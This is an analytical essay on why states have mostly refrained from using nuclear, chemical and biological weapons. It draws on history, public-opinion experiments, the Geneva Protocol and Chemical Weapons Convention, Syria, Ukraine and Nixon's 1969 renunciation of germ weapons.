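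The United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War even though Iraq had none, which suggests that an enemy's nuclear weapons are not the only restraint on a nuclear state. But the war is poor evidence for a taboo, because the United States was winning easily without them. Vietnam is a better test of whether leaders will accept a serious loss rather than use nuclear weapons, but the JASON study identified practical reasons not to use them there. No American war since 1945 clearly combines a large benefit from nuclear use with little fear of the consequences.

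Military and moral reasons are also harder to separate than the documents suggest. Tannenwald points out that the American army and marines gave up their nuclear weapons and that the armed forces built conventional alternatives. She treats both as effects of the taboo. If so, nuclear weapons were unnecessary in 1991 partly because planners had spent decades preparing to fight without them. The planners also had practical reasons to prepare this way, since a precise conventional bomb does less damage than a nuclear one to the attacker's own troops and to the territory it wants to hold.

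### Asking the public

Historical cases are few, so political scientists began to run experiments on the public. Typically, participants read a fictional news story about a war and say whether they would use nuclear weapons. The researchers vary one detail of the story and assign the versions at random, so differences between the groups' answers show the effect of that detail.

In a 2010 survey reported in *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013), about 750 Americans read a story about a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Different groups of respondents read different estimates of how likely a conventional strike was to destroy it. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when both kinds of strike were equally likely to succeed, and about half preferred it when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. People who opposed a nuclear strike mainly feared setting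 a precedent that other states could use against the United States or its allies. That objection is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo, since it is about the harmful consequences of using nuclear weapons.

A second experiment recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and that the United States had invaded (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). The president could continue the ground war and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrender. One group read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, another that it would kill two million, and a third that a conventional strike would kill 100,000.

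In the version with 100,000 deaths, 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the ground war. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* reports that 60% would approve if the president ordered the strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. In a separate poll that year, only 46% of Americans said bombing Japan had been right, down from 85% in August 1945, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Americans seem more willing to disapprove of a past bombing than to reject one that would save soldiers now.

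Comparing the nuclear strike with the conventional version is the best way to measure how people feel about nuclear weapons in particular, because both strikes kill 100,000 civilians. The conventional strike had 67% support, 11 points more than the nuclear one. Some Americans therefore object to the nuclear weapon itself, but far more would support the strike with either weapon.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, suspected that the experiment produced this result because it offered only two choices, both bad, and left out law and ethics. They repeated it with 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov and varied the questions. Their version concerned the saturation bombing of a city, so it tests the rule against killing civilians more directly than it tests the nuclear taboo.

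| Experiment and question | Share choosing the strike |
|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino: nuclear strike or ground war | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino: conventional strike or ground war | 67% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery: strike or ground war | 57% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery: same choice, after a question about whether attacking civilians is wrong | 46% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery: "What would you do as president?", answered freely | 34% |

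OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that nearly half of those who could answer freely rejected both options and proposed negotiating, withdrawing or bombing only military targets. The fall in support from 57% to 46% is good evidence that a reminder of ethics changes minds, since the researchers chose who received it. Support was also lower among people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal (45%, against 72% of those who did not), but this is weaker evidence because people who know the law may differ in other ways.

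When people answer freely, they say what they would like to do, but a president at war might have run out of good options. Sagan and Valentino's design is therefore more informative about a desperate situation, while Carpenter and Montgomery's is more informative about whether the public would accept that the situation was desperate. Even 34% is a large minority for a supposedly unthinkable act. The surveys may also have side effects, since Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found in *Breaking Bad?* that asking people their preferences about war crimes left them with a worse understanding of what the law requires.

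*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent experiment, varies the number of American soldiers at risk. It surveyed 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024, using fourteen versions of the Iran story. In most versions, a nuclear strike would prevent any further American deaths.

When the story gave no figure for American deaths, 13.8% of respondents chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. At 40,000 American deaths, 50% did. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth chose a nuclear strike. If everyone held the taboo, support would have stayed low in every version of the story. But half the respondents still refused the smaller strike at the highest American death toll, which suggests that the taboo is firm for many people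 and weak or absent for others.

Respondents who held at least five of the eight attitudes that the researchers classed as punitive, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose the strike as those who held one or none. These attitudes largely explained why Republicans supported the strikes more than Democrats did. Later in the survey, respondents could choose between the ground war and either size of strike. Of those who had first chosen to kill 100,000 people, 11.6% switched to killing two million, although the story gave them no military reason to.

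The percentages do not represent the whole country, because the researchers recruited paid volunteers online and asked for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The rise in support is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned people to each version.

Paul's explanation also predicts that foreigners would condemn a country that used the bomb. *NSC 68*, an American planning paper from 1950, predicted that people in Western Europe would object to a nuclear war on the Soviet Union more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested that idea with experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. As Schwartz explains in Lawfare, respondents supported a strike by an ally or partner at least as much as one by their own government, and support for the foreign strikes ranged from 37% to 54%. None of the hypothetical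 targets had nuclear weapons. The results suggest that leaders may overestimate how much foreign publics would object, but an exaggerated fear can still restrain them.

### From the public to leaders

Because the president decides whether to use the bomb, the surveys are most useful for judging whether public opinion would stop a president who wanted to use it. Sagan and Valentino think it probably would not. But the fictional story in their surveys leaves out much of what people would hear in a real crisis. Its Joint Chiefs made no recommendation, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* argues that foreign policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested a strike. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino's later research found that Americans' views shift with the arguments they read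 in the press.

The surveys are weaker evidence of what leaders believe. Respondents answer in minutes and do not have to face allies or risk a wider war. War games, in which officials act out a crisis over several days, provide better evidence. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 games that American policymakers and officers had played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, including against enemies that had none. Games have no real casualties, and players know that colleagues are watching, but these players had jobs close to the real decision.

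Military training does not seem to make people more willing, in principle, to use nuclear weapons. In a Human Security Lab survey published by UMass Amherst, 83% of the general public, and the same share of serving and former military personnel, said that another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. But respondents were asked for a general rule, with no soldiers' lives at stake, which makes that answer easier to give. In the Iran experiments, people abandoned such answers when soldiers' lives were at stake.

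*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, criticises the experiments on more basic grounds. It accepts that they have produced impressive evidence of how little norms shape public attitudes, but argues that the theory behind them makes it harder to explain why states have not used the bomb. The archives show one difficulty. Emmerson saw the world's moral revulsion as harmful to American policy, and a questionnaire that sorts answers into "moral" and "practical" could not classify that view.

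### What 81 years without use can prove

It is tempting to read the long record as proof that the danger is small. Suppose that every year carries the same chance, p, that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of 81 years without use is then (1 − p)^81. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

The record since 1945 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of nuclear use as high as about 3.7%, a figure found by the usual shortcut of dividing three by the number of years. If the true chance were higher, a record with no use would occur less than one time in 20.

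| Yearly chance of use | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 18% |
| 2% | 19% | 33% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 52% |

These rows represent very different levels of risk, but the record since 1945 is weak evidence for distinguishing between the lower ones. Going this long without nuclear use in war is only about twice as likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% as if it is 1%.

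The yearly chance of nuclear use has also not been constant, because the danger is concentrated in crises. If leaders had only ten serious occasions to use the bomb, their restraint on all ten would be compatible with a chance of use as high as 26% on each. The calculation does not favour any one explanation of non-use, since deterrence, a taboo and luck could each produce the same 81 years.

Near misses provide evidence that the record of non-use alone does not. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him. Other accounts describe a less dramatic incident.

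There were several false alarms in later years. On 9 November 1979 American warning computers showed a mass Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a test scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because sunlight on clouds had registered as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was opened before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

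In a 2014 report, Chatham House, a London research institute, counted 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. How alarming that is depends on how likely each case was to end in use. If the chance was 2% each time, the chance of at least one use was about 23%. At 10% each, it was about 75%. The record of non-use cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because 13 cases without use are compatible with a chance of up to about 21% each.

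Historians disagree about how likely false alarms were to cause nuclear war because the same incident can look like luck or like a system working. In 1979, US computers falsely showed a Soviet attack, and several independent sensors contradicted them, as the designers intended. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only a few minutes to judge a warning of five missiles and relied partly on a guess that a real attack would involve more, although he could not have launched anything himself. The incidents show that a leader's moral beliefs do not protect against accidental war, since a president who would never strike first might still retaliate in response to a false alarm.

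### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a new test. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power had promised to fight for it. On the day of the invasion, President Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September, after Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff".

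American intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons as high as 50% if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The forecast was never tested, because the lines did not collapse and Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson in good order in November 2022.

By late 2026 Russia had still not used a nuclear weapon, even though Ukraine had attacked Crimea, invaded the Russian region of Kursk in 2024 and destroyed bombers at Russian air bases in 2025. This is evidence against the simple pessimistic view that a nuclear state losing ground to a non-nuclear one will soon use nuclear weapons. It does not show why Putin held back, because he had several possible reasons. The United States had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and Russia needed Chinese trade. Ukrainian troops were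 spread out and so were poor targets, much like Chinese troops in Korea. Putin may also have had some moral reluctance, but the open threats suggest that he did not regard the subject as forbidden.

Russia's nuclear restraint in Ukraine may also depend on how the war has gone. Russia has suffered setbacks but not a defeat that threatened its government, which is when deterrence and reputation would matter least. In November 2024, it broadened the conditions under which its doctrine allows nuclear use.

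Russia's nuclear threats limited Western help to Ukraine even though no nuclear weapon was used. NATO governments ruled out sending troops to fight and delayed sending some long-range weapons, partly for fear of escalation, but they kept arming Ukraine.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans and later opposed them, compared using nuclear weapons as a threat to pointing a gun at someone without pulling the trigger. By that standard, nuclear states use their weapons every day. They have about 12,000 warheads between them, and American, British and French missile submarines are always on patrol. Eisenhower's plans for Korea, Baker's hints to Iraq and Putin's speeches all relied on the possibility that the weapons would be fired. Deterrence keeps the peace only if that possibility is credible, so governments keep forces ready to fire. States that gave up nuclear weapons would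 need another way to protect themselves, and none of the nine nuclear states has yet found one it prefers.

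## Why was poison gas used in the First World War and mostly held back in the Second?

Armies used poison gas freely in the First World War and mostly held it back in the Second. Gas is an unusually useful case because many of the same countries fought in both wars and had it available each time.

### How the first ban failed

The great powers agreed to ban gas shells before any army had fired one in battle. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, they promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ban did not cover shells that also scattered shrapnel, because spreading gas was not their sole purpose, and German gunners fired shells of this kind, containing an irritant, in October 1914. It also did not cover gas released without a projectile.

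Germany used the second gap on 22 April 1915 at Ypres in Belgium, when its troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre note that the declaration technically allowed this, although another Hague rule banned poison and poisoned weapons. The French had already experimented with tear gas grenades, so each side could accuse the other of using gas first.

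French and Algerian troops fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. But the German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German gas effort, complained afterwards that Germany would have won if it had launched a full-scale offensive instead. Within weeks Allied soldiers had crude masks, and Germany had lost the advantage of surprise.

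The Allies condemned the attack and then copied it. Lieutenant General Sir Charles Ferguson, who commanded a British corps, called gas "a cowardly form of warfare" (NDU Press, 2020) but thought Britain should use it if it could not win otherwise. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and some of it drifted back over British troops. By 1916 France was firing gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped applying once a country that had not signed it joined the war, as the United States did in 1917.

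A common estimate is that gas caused 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, of whom about 90,000 died, roughly 1% of all the soldiers killed. The International Churchill Society attributes only 4% of combat casualties to gas. Gas had not proved decisive, but Haber predicted in 1919 that no army would be able to ignore it in a future war.

### A promise not to go first

Governments tried again in 1925, at a conference in Geneva. France suggested a separate agreement against gas, and Poland proposed adding germ weapons. The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) banned the use of both in war. It did not forbid states to make or store them, and had no system for checking compliance, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains. It also implicitly left out civil wars.

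The protocol was a contract among its members. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a member attacked with gas could reply in kind, and members had no obligations under it to countries that had not joined. Many governments, including those of Britain and the Soviet Union, stated these limits in formal reservations. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* lists the same reservations for Spain and South Africa, and shows that all four countries also declared that they would not be bound if an enemy's ally broke the rules. Sweden and Switzerland joined without reservations.

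With these reservations, the ban became a promise not to use gas first. Governments also had a reason to keep stocks, since they could not threaten to retaliate with a weapon they did not have. The United States and Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so it did not bind either of them in the Second World War.

### Accidents that nobody answered

Most governments expected gas in the next war, and Britain issued gas masks to its whole population. In 1939 Britain and Germany promised each other not to use it first. Apart from isolated incidents, neither side in Europe used gas on the battlefield during the war, although both had large stocks and each in turn faced defeat.

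The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation. Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) attributes Germany's restraint entirely to mutual deterrence. British planning supports this view. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes Churchill's September 1940 order for a study of retaliation against German civilians "on the largest scale possible". He added that Britain should never start using gas but must be able to reply. In 1942 he promised Stalin that Britain would answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as if it were an attack on Britain.

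But fear of retaliation also restrained Britain and Germany from bombing cities, and that restraint ended after a stray German raid on London in August 1940. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes several accidents with gas that either side could have used as an excuse to begin gas warfare, but neither did.

| Incident | Response |
|---|---|
| Polish troops use mustard gas defending a bridge in September 1939, killing and injuring Germans | German officers assume that Poland's high command did not order it, and General Halder stops the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda |
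| German units report five Soviet gas attacks in the summer of 1941, and twelve soldiers have mustard gas wounds | The high command concedes that there may have been one gas bomb, and otherwise ignores the reports |
| German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 | The Allies censor the news, and prepare a statement that they will not use gas first |
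| A German shell hits an Allied gas store at Anzio, in Italy, and a cloud drifts towards the German lines | The Allied commander says it was an accident, and the German commander believes it |

At Bari, the raid and the gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers and sailors. According to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy, one reason for the secrecy was the fear that an enemy who learned of Allied gas stocks might assume the worst and attack first. The Allies worried about retaliation, but in this security dilemma the same worry could have pushed either side to strike first, since gas was most effective in a surprise attack.

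### Armies that disliked gas

Legro attributes the difference in how bombs and gas were used to military culture, meaning an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. The Royal Air Force had spent twenty years teaching that bombing an enemy's homeland wins wars, so it wanted to escalate. No British service had a similar belief in gas. Army officers had disliked the civilian chemists and special gas companies of the First World War, and the air force did not want to give up money or bomb loads for gas. The German army planned fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed by contaminating the ground and filling the supply lines with bulky equipment.

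He compares submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the same war, so a difference in the stakes cannot explain the different outcomes. His theory fits all seven episodes he examines. Three rival theories, which attribute escalation to chance, insecurity or standard military routines, predicted that accidents with gas would escalate, but the accidents did not.

The weakness of Legro's argument is that he judged the militaries' cultures himself, and a military's dislike of gas is hard to tell from a sound judgement that gas is not much use. An army that depends on speed has a practical reason to avoid a weapon that slows it down. Legro replies that all the main belligerents saw some military value in gas. In July 1944, for example, British planners thought gas might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled in France or Italy.

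He also argues that Britain held back even when the danger of retaliation had passed. In 1942 the army ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because India was vulnerable to a Japanese gas attack. By 1944 India was safer, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. This supports his argument less than it seems to, because a gas war with Japan could have spread to Europe, where Allied troops had just landed in Normandy.

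Germany also had practical problems. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, found that many of Germany's newest gases were not ready to deliver when the war began. Early victories without gas and a growing shortage of raw materials then made it a lower priority. Fear of retaliation also significantly influenced at least the armed forces. However, Germany was poorly prepared partly because of its earlier choices, since a military that wanted gas more would have prepared better.

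### What Churchill was willing to do

Britain came closest to using gas first in the summer of 1940, when it expected a German invasion. General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using it against troops landing on the coast. Other officers objected, and one wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill supported the idea, writing in a memo of 30 June that there could be no better places to use mustard gas than the beaches where the Germans had landed (quoted in The Independent's *Churchill’s secret chemical war*). The air force prepared to spray the gas from aircraft.

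The invasion never came, so nobody can know whether Churchill would have ordered the use of gas. But the plan counts against every simple explanation of restraint. Britain had promised not to use gas first and could expect German retaliation against its cities, yet a threat to national survival was enough to make its leaders prepare to break that promise. The proposal also came from the army, which Legro describes as hostile to gas. The officers' objections show that some of them also had moral reasons for restraint.

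Churchill raised the subject again on 6 July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and he expected rockets to follow. He told the chiefs of staff that he might later ask them to "drench" Germany with gas, and he wanted "sensible people" to study the matter in cold blood. The Herald reports that he pressed for plans covering the populations of 100 German cities. Julian Lewis' *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* finds that he had not asked for germ warfare to be considered, although a 1981 BBC report said he had advocated using anthrax.

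The chiefs reported on 26 July that starting a gas war would do Britain more harm than good. Lewis points out that their report relied entirely on military arguments. Legro adds that the air force led the opposition because it did not want gas to replace the explosives and incendiaries its bombers carried. He thinks the air force's culture kept it from seeing that those bombs were not working as intended. Churchill replied that he was not convinced, but that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors" at once.

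That remark suggests that two of the explanations worked together. The warriors decided the matter, since their report was the immediate reason he gave up. The parsons were the moral critics he expected to face if he went ahead. Churchill considered their objection absurd, as Eisenhower later considered the taboo on nuclear weapons, but still counted it as a reason against using gas.

### Germany at the end

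Germany's restraint in 1945 is the hardest case for deterrence to explain, because Hitler's government was about to be destroyed whatever it did. It also had nerve agents, which were deadlier than any gas the Allies possessed. German leaders had no general moral objection to gas, since they used it to murder Jews and other prisoners in extermination camps.

Some of Hitler's circle wanted to use the new gases. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that Joseph Goebbels and Robert Ley had urged their use, but that military leaders opposed it because the Allies controlled the air, according to a 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past's *War Crime Trials*. Speer also claimed to have held up production against Hitler's wishes. In testimony published by PHDN, Otto Ambros, a chemical company director, said at his own trial that Speer had consulted him about another proposal to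 use gas in August 1944. Both men were defendants and had good reason to describe themselves as opponents of gas warfare.

Documents from the time support the claim about the military. In February 1945 the German high command ordered its gas stocks moved away from the advancing Allies, even though transport was desperately short. After an accident at a depot that April, the high command wanted to stop moving the gas and tell the Allies where it was, so that they would not mistake a leak for an attack, but Hitler refused. Legro mentions one historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out.

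Deterrence can explain Germany's restraint if it worked on the officers rather than on Hitler. The officers could expect to outlive the regime, and Allied bombers could have gassed German cities almost at will. But if the army disliked gas, as Legro argues, its officers would have behaved the same way, so we can't tell from this case whether deterrence or that dislike mattered more.

### Gas against people who could not reply

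Other governments did use gas, nearly always against people who could not retaliate with gas. The most useful comparison is between one government's different enemies, because its leaders, gas stocks and moral views stayed roughly the same.

| Government | Used gas on | Held back against |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Britain, 1940–43 |
| Japan | China, from 1937 | American and British forces, apart from isolated incidents |
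| Iraq | Iran and Iraqi Kurds, 1980s | The American-led coalition, 1991 |

Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* recounts Italy's large-scale use of mustard gas in Ethiopia. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, but Ethiopia had no way to enforce it. According to ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), Saddam Hussein's attacks in the 1980s were the largest use of chemical weapons since the First World War. In March 1988 his forces killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Three years later he faced enemies with far more destructive weapons, including nuclear ones, and did not use gas on their troops.

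This is strong evidence for deterrence. If stigma alone had restrained these governments, it should have protected Ethiopians and Kurds as well as British and American soldiers. If gas had been useless, they would not have used it on anyone. But gas may have been more useful against troops and civilians without masks, who often could not retaliate either.

But the table includes only governments that used gas somewhere. Deterrence cannot explain why other governments did not use gas against enemies who had none. In 1919 Churchill, then war secretary, argued for using gas against rebels in Iraq and on India's north-west frontier. Accounts differ on which gases were considered. The International Churchill Society says nobody proposed the lethal gases chlorine or phosgene, while Trench Art says Churchill favoured mainly tear gas but also considered mustard gas in Iraq. In the end Britain made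 no chemical attacks on the rebels in Iraq.

The Pacific war is a better test of whether fear of retaliation explains the restraint, because by 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States. The United States had large gas stocks and had never ratified the Geneva Protocol. American troops were killing Japanese soldiers in caves with flamethrowers, yet Legro notes that some people on the Allied side considered gas illegitimate for the same task. President Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas and promised to use it only in reply. Fear of retaliation still played some part, because Germany was in the war until May and Japan could have gassed Chinese civilians. Army chief of staff General Marshall was considering gas for the fighting in Japan when the war ended. But it is hard to explain why gas seemed worse than flamethrowers without some kind of stigma.

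### How stigma works

The political scientist Richard Price emphasises accidents of history, rather than anything special about how gas kills, in explaining why people came to see it as uniquely illegitimate. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he says that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. He compares the prohibition on gas to a dotted line around 1900 that had become a solid red one by 2000. The belief that armies should never use gas grew stronger the longer they went without using it.

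Most governments that used gas denied it, which implied that no respectable state would use it and so helped to strengthen the taboo. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, outside Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, partly because both sides in Syria's civil war denied using chemical weapons.

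Denying a gas attack shows only that the user expected consequences if caught, not that the user thought gas was wrong. The consequences themselves are better evidence of stigma, because they came from other people's beliefs. By the summer of 2013, Syria's civil war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and the United States had stayed out. It threatened air strikes only after the gas attack that August. Under that threat, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons.

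Stigma can help deter gas attacks on people who cannot retaliate, if it leads a stronger country to punish the attacker on their behalf. It is much less reliable than the victims' own ability to retaliate. Iran complained to the United Nations about Iraq's gas attacks throughout the 1980s, but no outside power punished Iraq, because most of them wanted Iran to lose. The Syrian government kept using chlorine and sarin after 2013, even though the United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018.

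### Banning the stocks as well

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, closed most of the gaps in the Geneva Protocol. Members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons in any circumstances, even to retaliate. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member declares its weapons, the plants that made them and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors watched the destruction of the declared weapons, and they still visit civilian plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The inspected state may hide unrelated secrets if it shows in another way that it is complying.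 This eases the trade-off between transparency and security, but no member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents in total. Russia had the largest stock, at about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, and no declared stockpiles remained worldwide. This is one of the largest acts of voluntary disarmament on record, though it involved weapons that both countries' armed forces could do without.

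Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, concludes that bans need institutions able to enforce them. That fits the destruction of the stocks, which inspectors could count, but it fits the Second World War less well, because armies then held back without any inspectors. The Convention also forbids members to answer gas with gas, which removes a threat that had helped to restrain those armies. Victims now have to rely on conventional force, sanctions or help from other countries.

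### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and other countries helped to destroy them, but the declaration was incomplete. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria listed 26 sites, and that information later given to the OPCW suggested more than 100 others may have been involved. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had attributed seven chemical attacks in Syria to government forces or Islamic State. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state before.

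The inspectors learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites the new government had opened to them, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration in June, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The watchdog's members restored Syria's voting rights in July, Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

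In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its supervision since 2014. Nineteen of the 26 problems inspectors had found in Syria's declaration remained open in September, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, and some may involve large quantities of weapons. Inspectors found more suspected chemical weapons equipment in early November.

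Syria shows how much a verification system depends on the government it is inspecting. For eleven years the OPCW had good reason to believe that Assad was hiding weapons, but it could not find or remove them. A change of government achieved more in a few months than the treaty's legal powers had. But because the inspectors had refused to accept Syria's declaration, the case stayed open until they could get in.

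### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian forces have broken this rule more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that troops needed medical care in about 3,000 cases. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS, a common tear gas, was present at the front. Ukraine then asked the OPCW to examine samples from three further incidents that October (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covers more visits.

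None of this established who had used the gas. On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, conducted with OPCW help, that for the first time linked an attack to the Russian military. It concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that part of the evidence was a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

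Ukraine, not the OPCW, found Russia responsible. The OPCW's approved laboratories confirmed that the samples contained CS, and its staff judged the investigation's methods sound, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Britain also blames Russia for poisonings with banned agents, including the 2018 nerve agent attack in England that led to Dawn Sturgess's death, and has raised reports of chemical attacks in Sudan.

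If Ukraine's figures are roughly right, Russia has broken the Convention routinely while staying well below the level of Ypres or Ghouta. Tear gas rarely kills by itself, but it drives soldiers out of trenches and buildings into the open, where the other side can shoot them. It also risks escalation, because soldiers under attack cannot tell at once whether a gas is lethal and may respond as if it were.

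## What happens when a ban on germ weapons cannot be checked?

International inspectors watched the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, but the treaty against germ weapons has no inspectors. The United States gave up its germ weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it to. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a huge secret expansion of their germ weapons programme.

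### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for an immediate review of American chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the papers that followed, including a report for a National Security Council meeting on 18 November. A week later Nixon announced his decision. His written order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced germ warfare of every kind, limited American work to defensive research and asked for a plan to dispose of the stocks. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

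In the same order, Nixon kept chemical weapons so that the United States could deter a gas attack or answer one in kind. He saw no such need for germ weapons, because American nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, later recalled Nixon saying he would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Officials also doubted that germ weapons would be much use in a war. Field trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could kill over very large areas, but they acted slowly, depended on the weather and might spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warned that the consequences could be uncontrollable. Scientists outside the government, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also argued that few states could afford nuclear weapons,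 so by perfecting a cheap alternative the United States would teach poorer states how to threaten it.

The public was also uneasy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics at home and at the United Nations objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing germ weapons let Nixon respond to these critics while keeping tear gas and herbicides, which he exempted from his order.

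This was real restraint, because the United States had working germ weapons and gave them up without a promise from Moscow to do the same. But nobody in the government had to give up a weapon he thought decisive. In 1950 the Pentagon had pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, while in 1969 the secretary of defense wanted to get rid of the germ programme.

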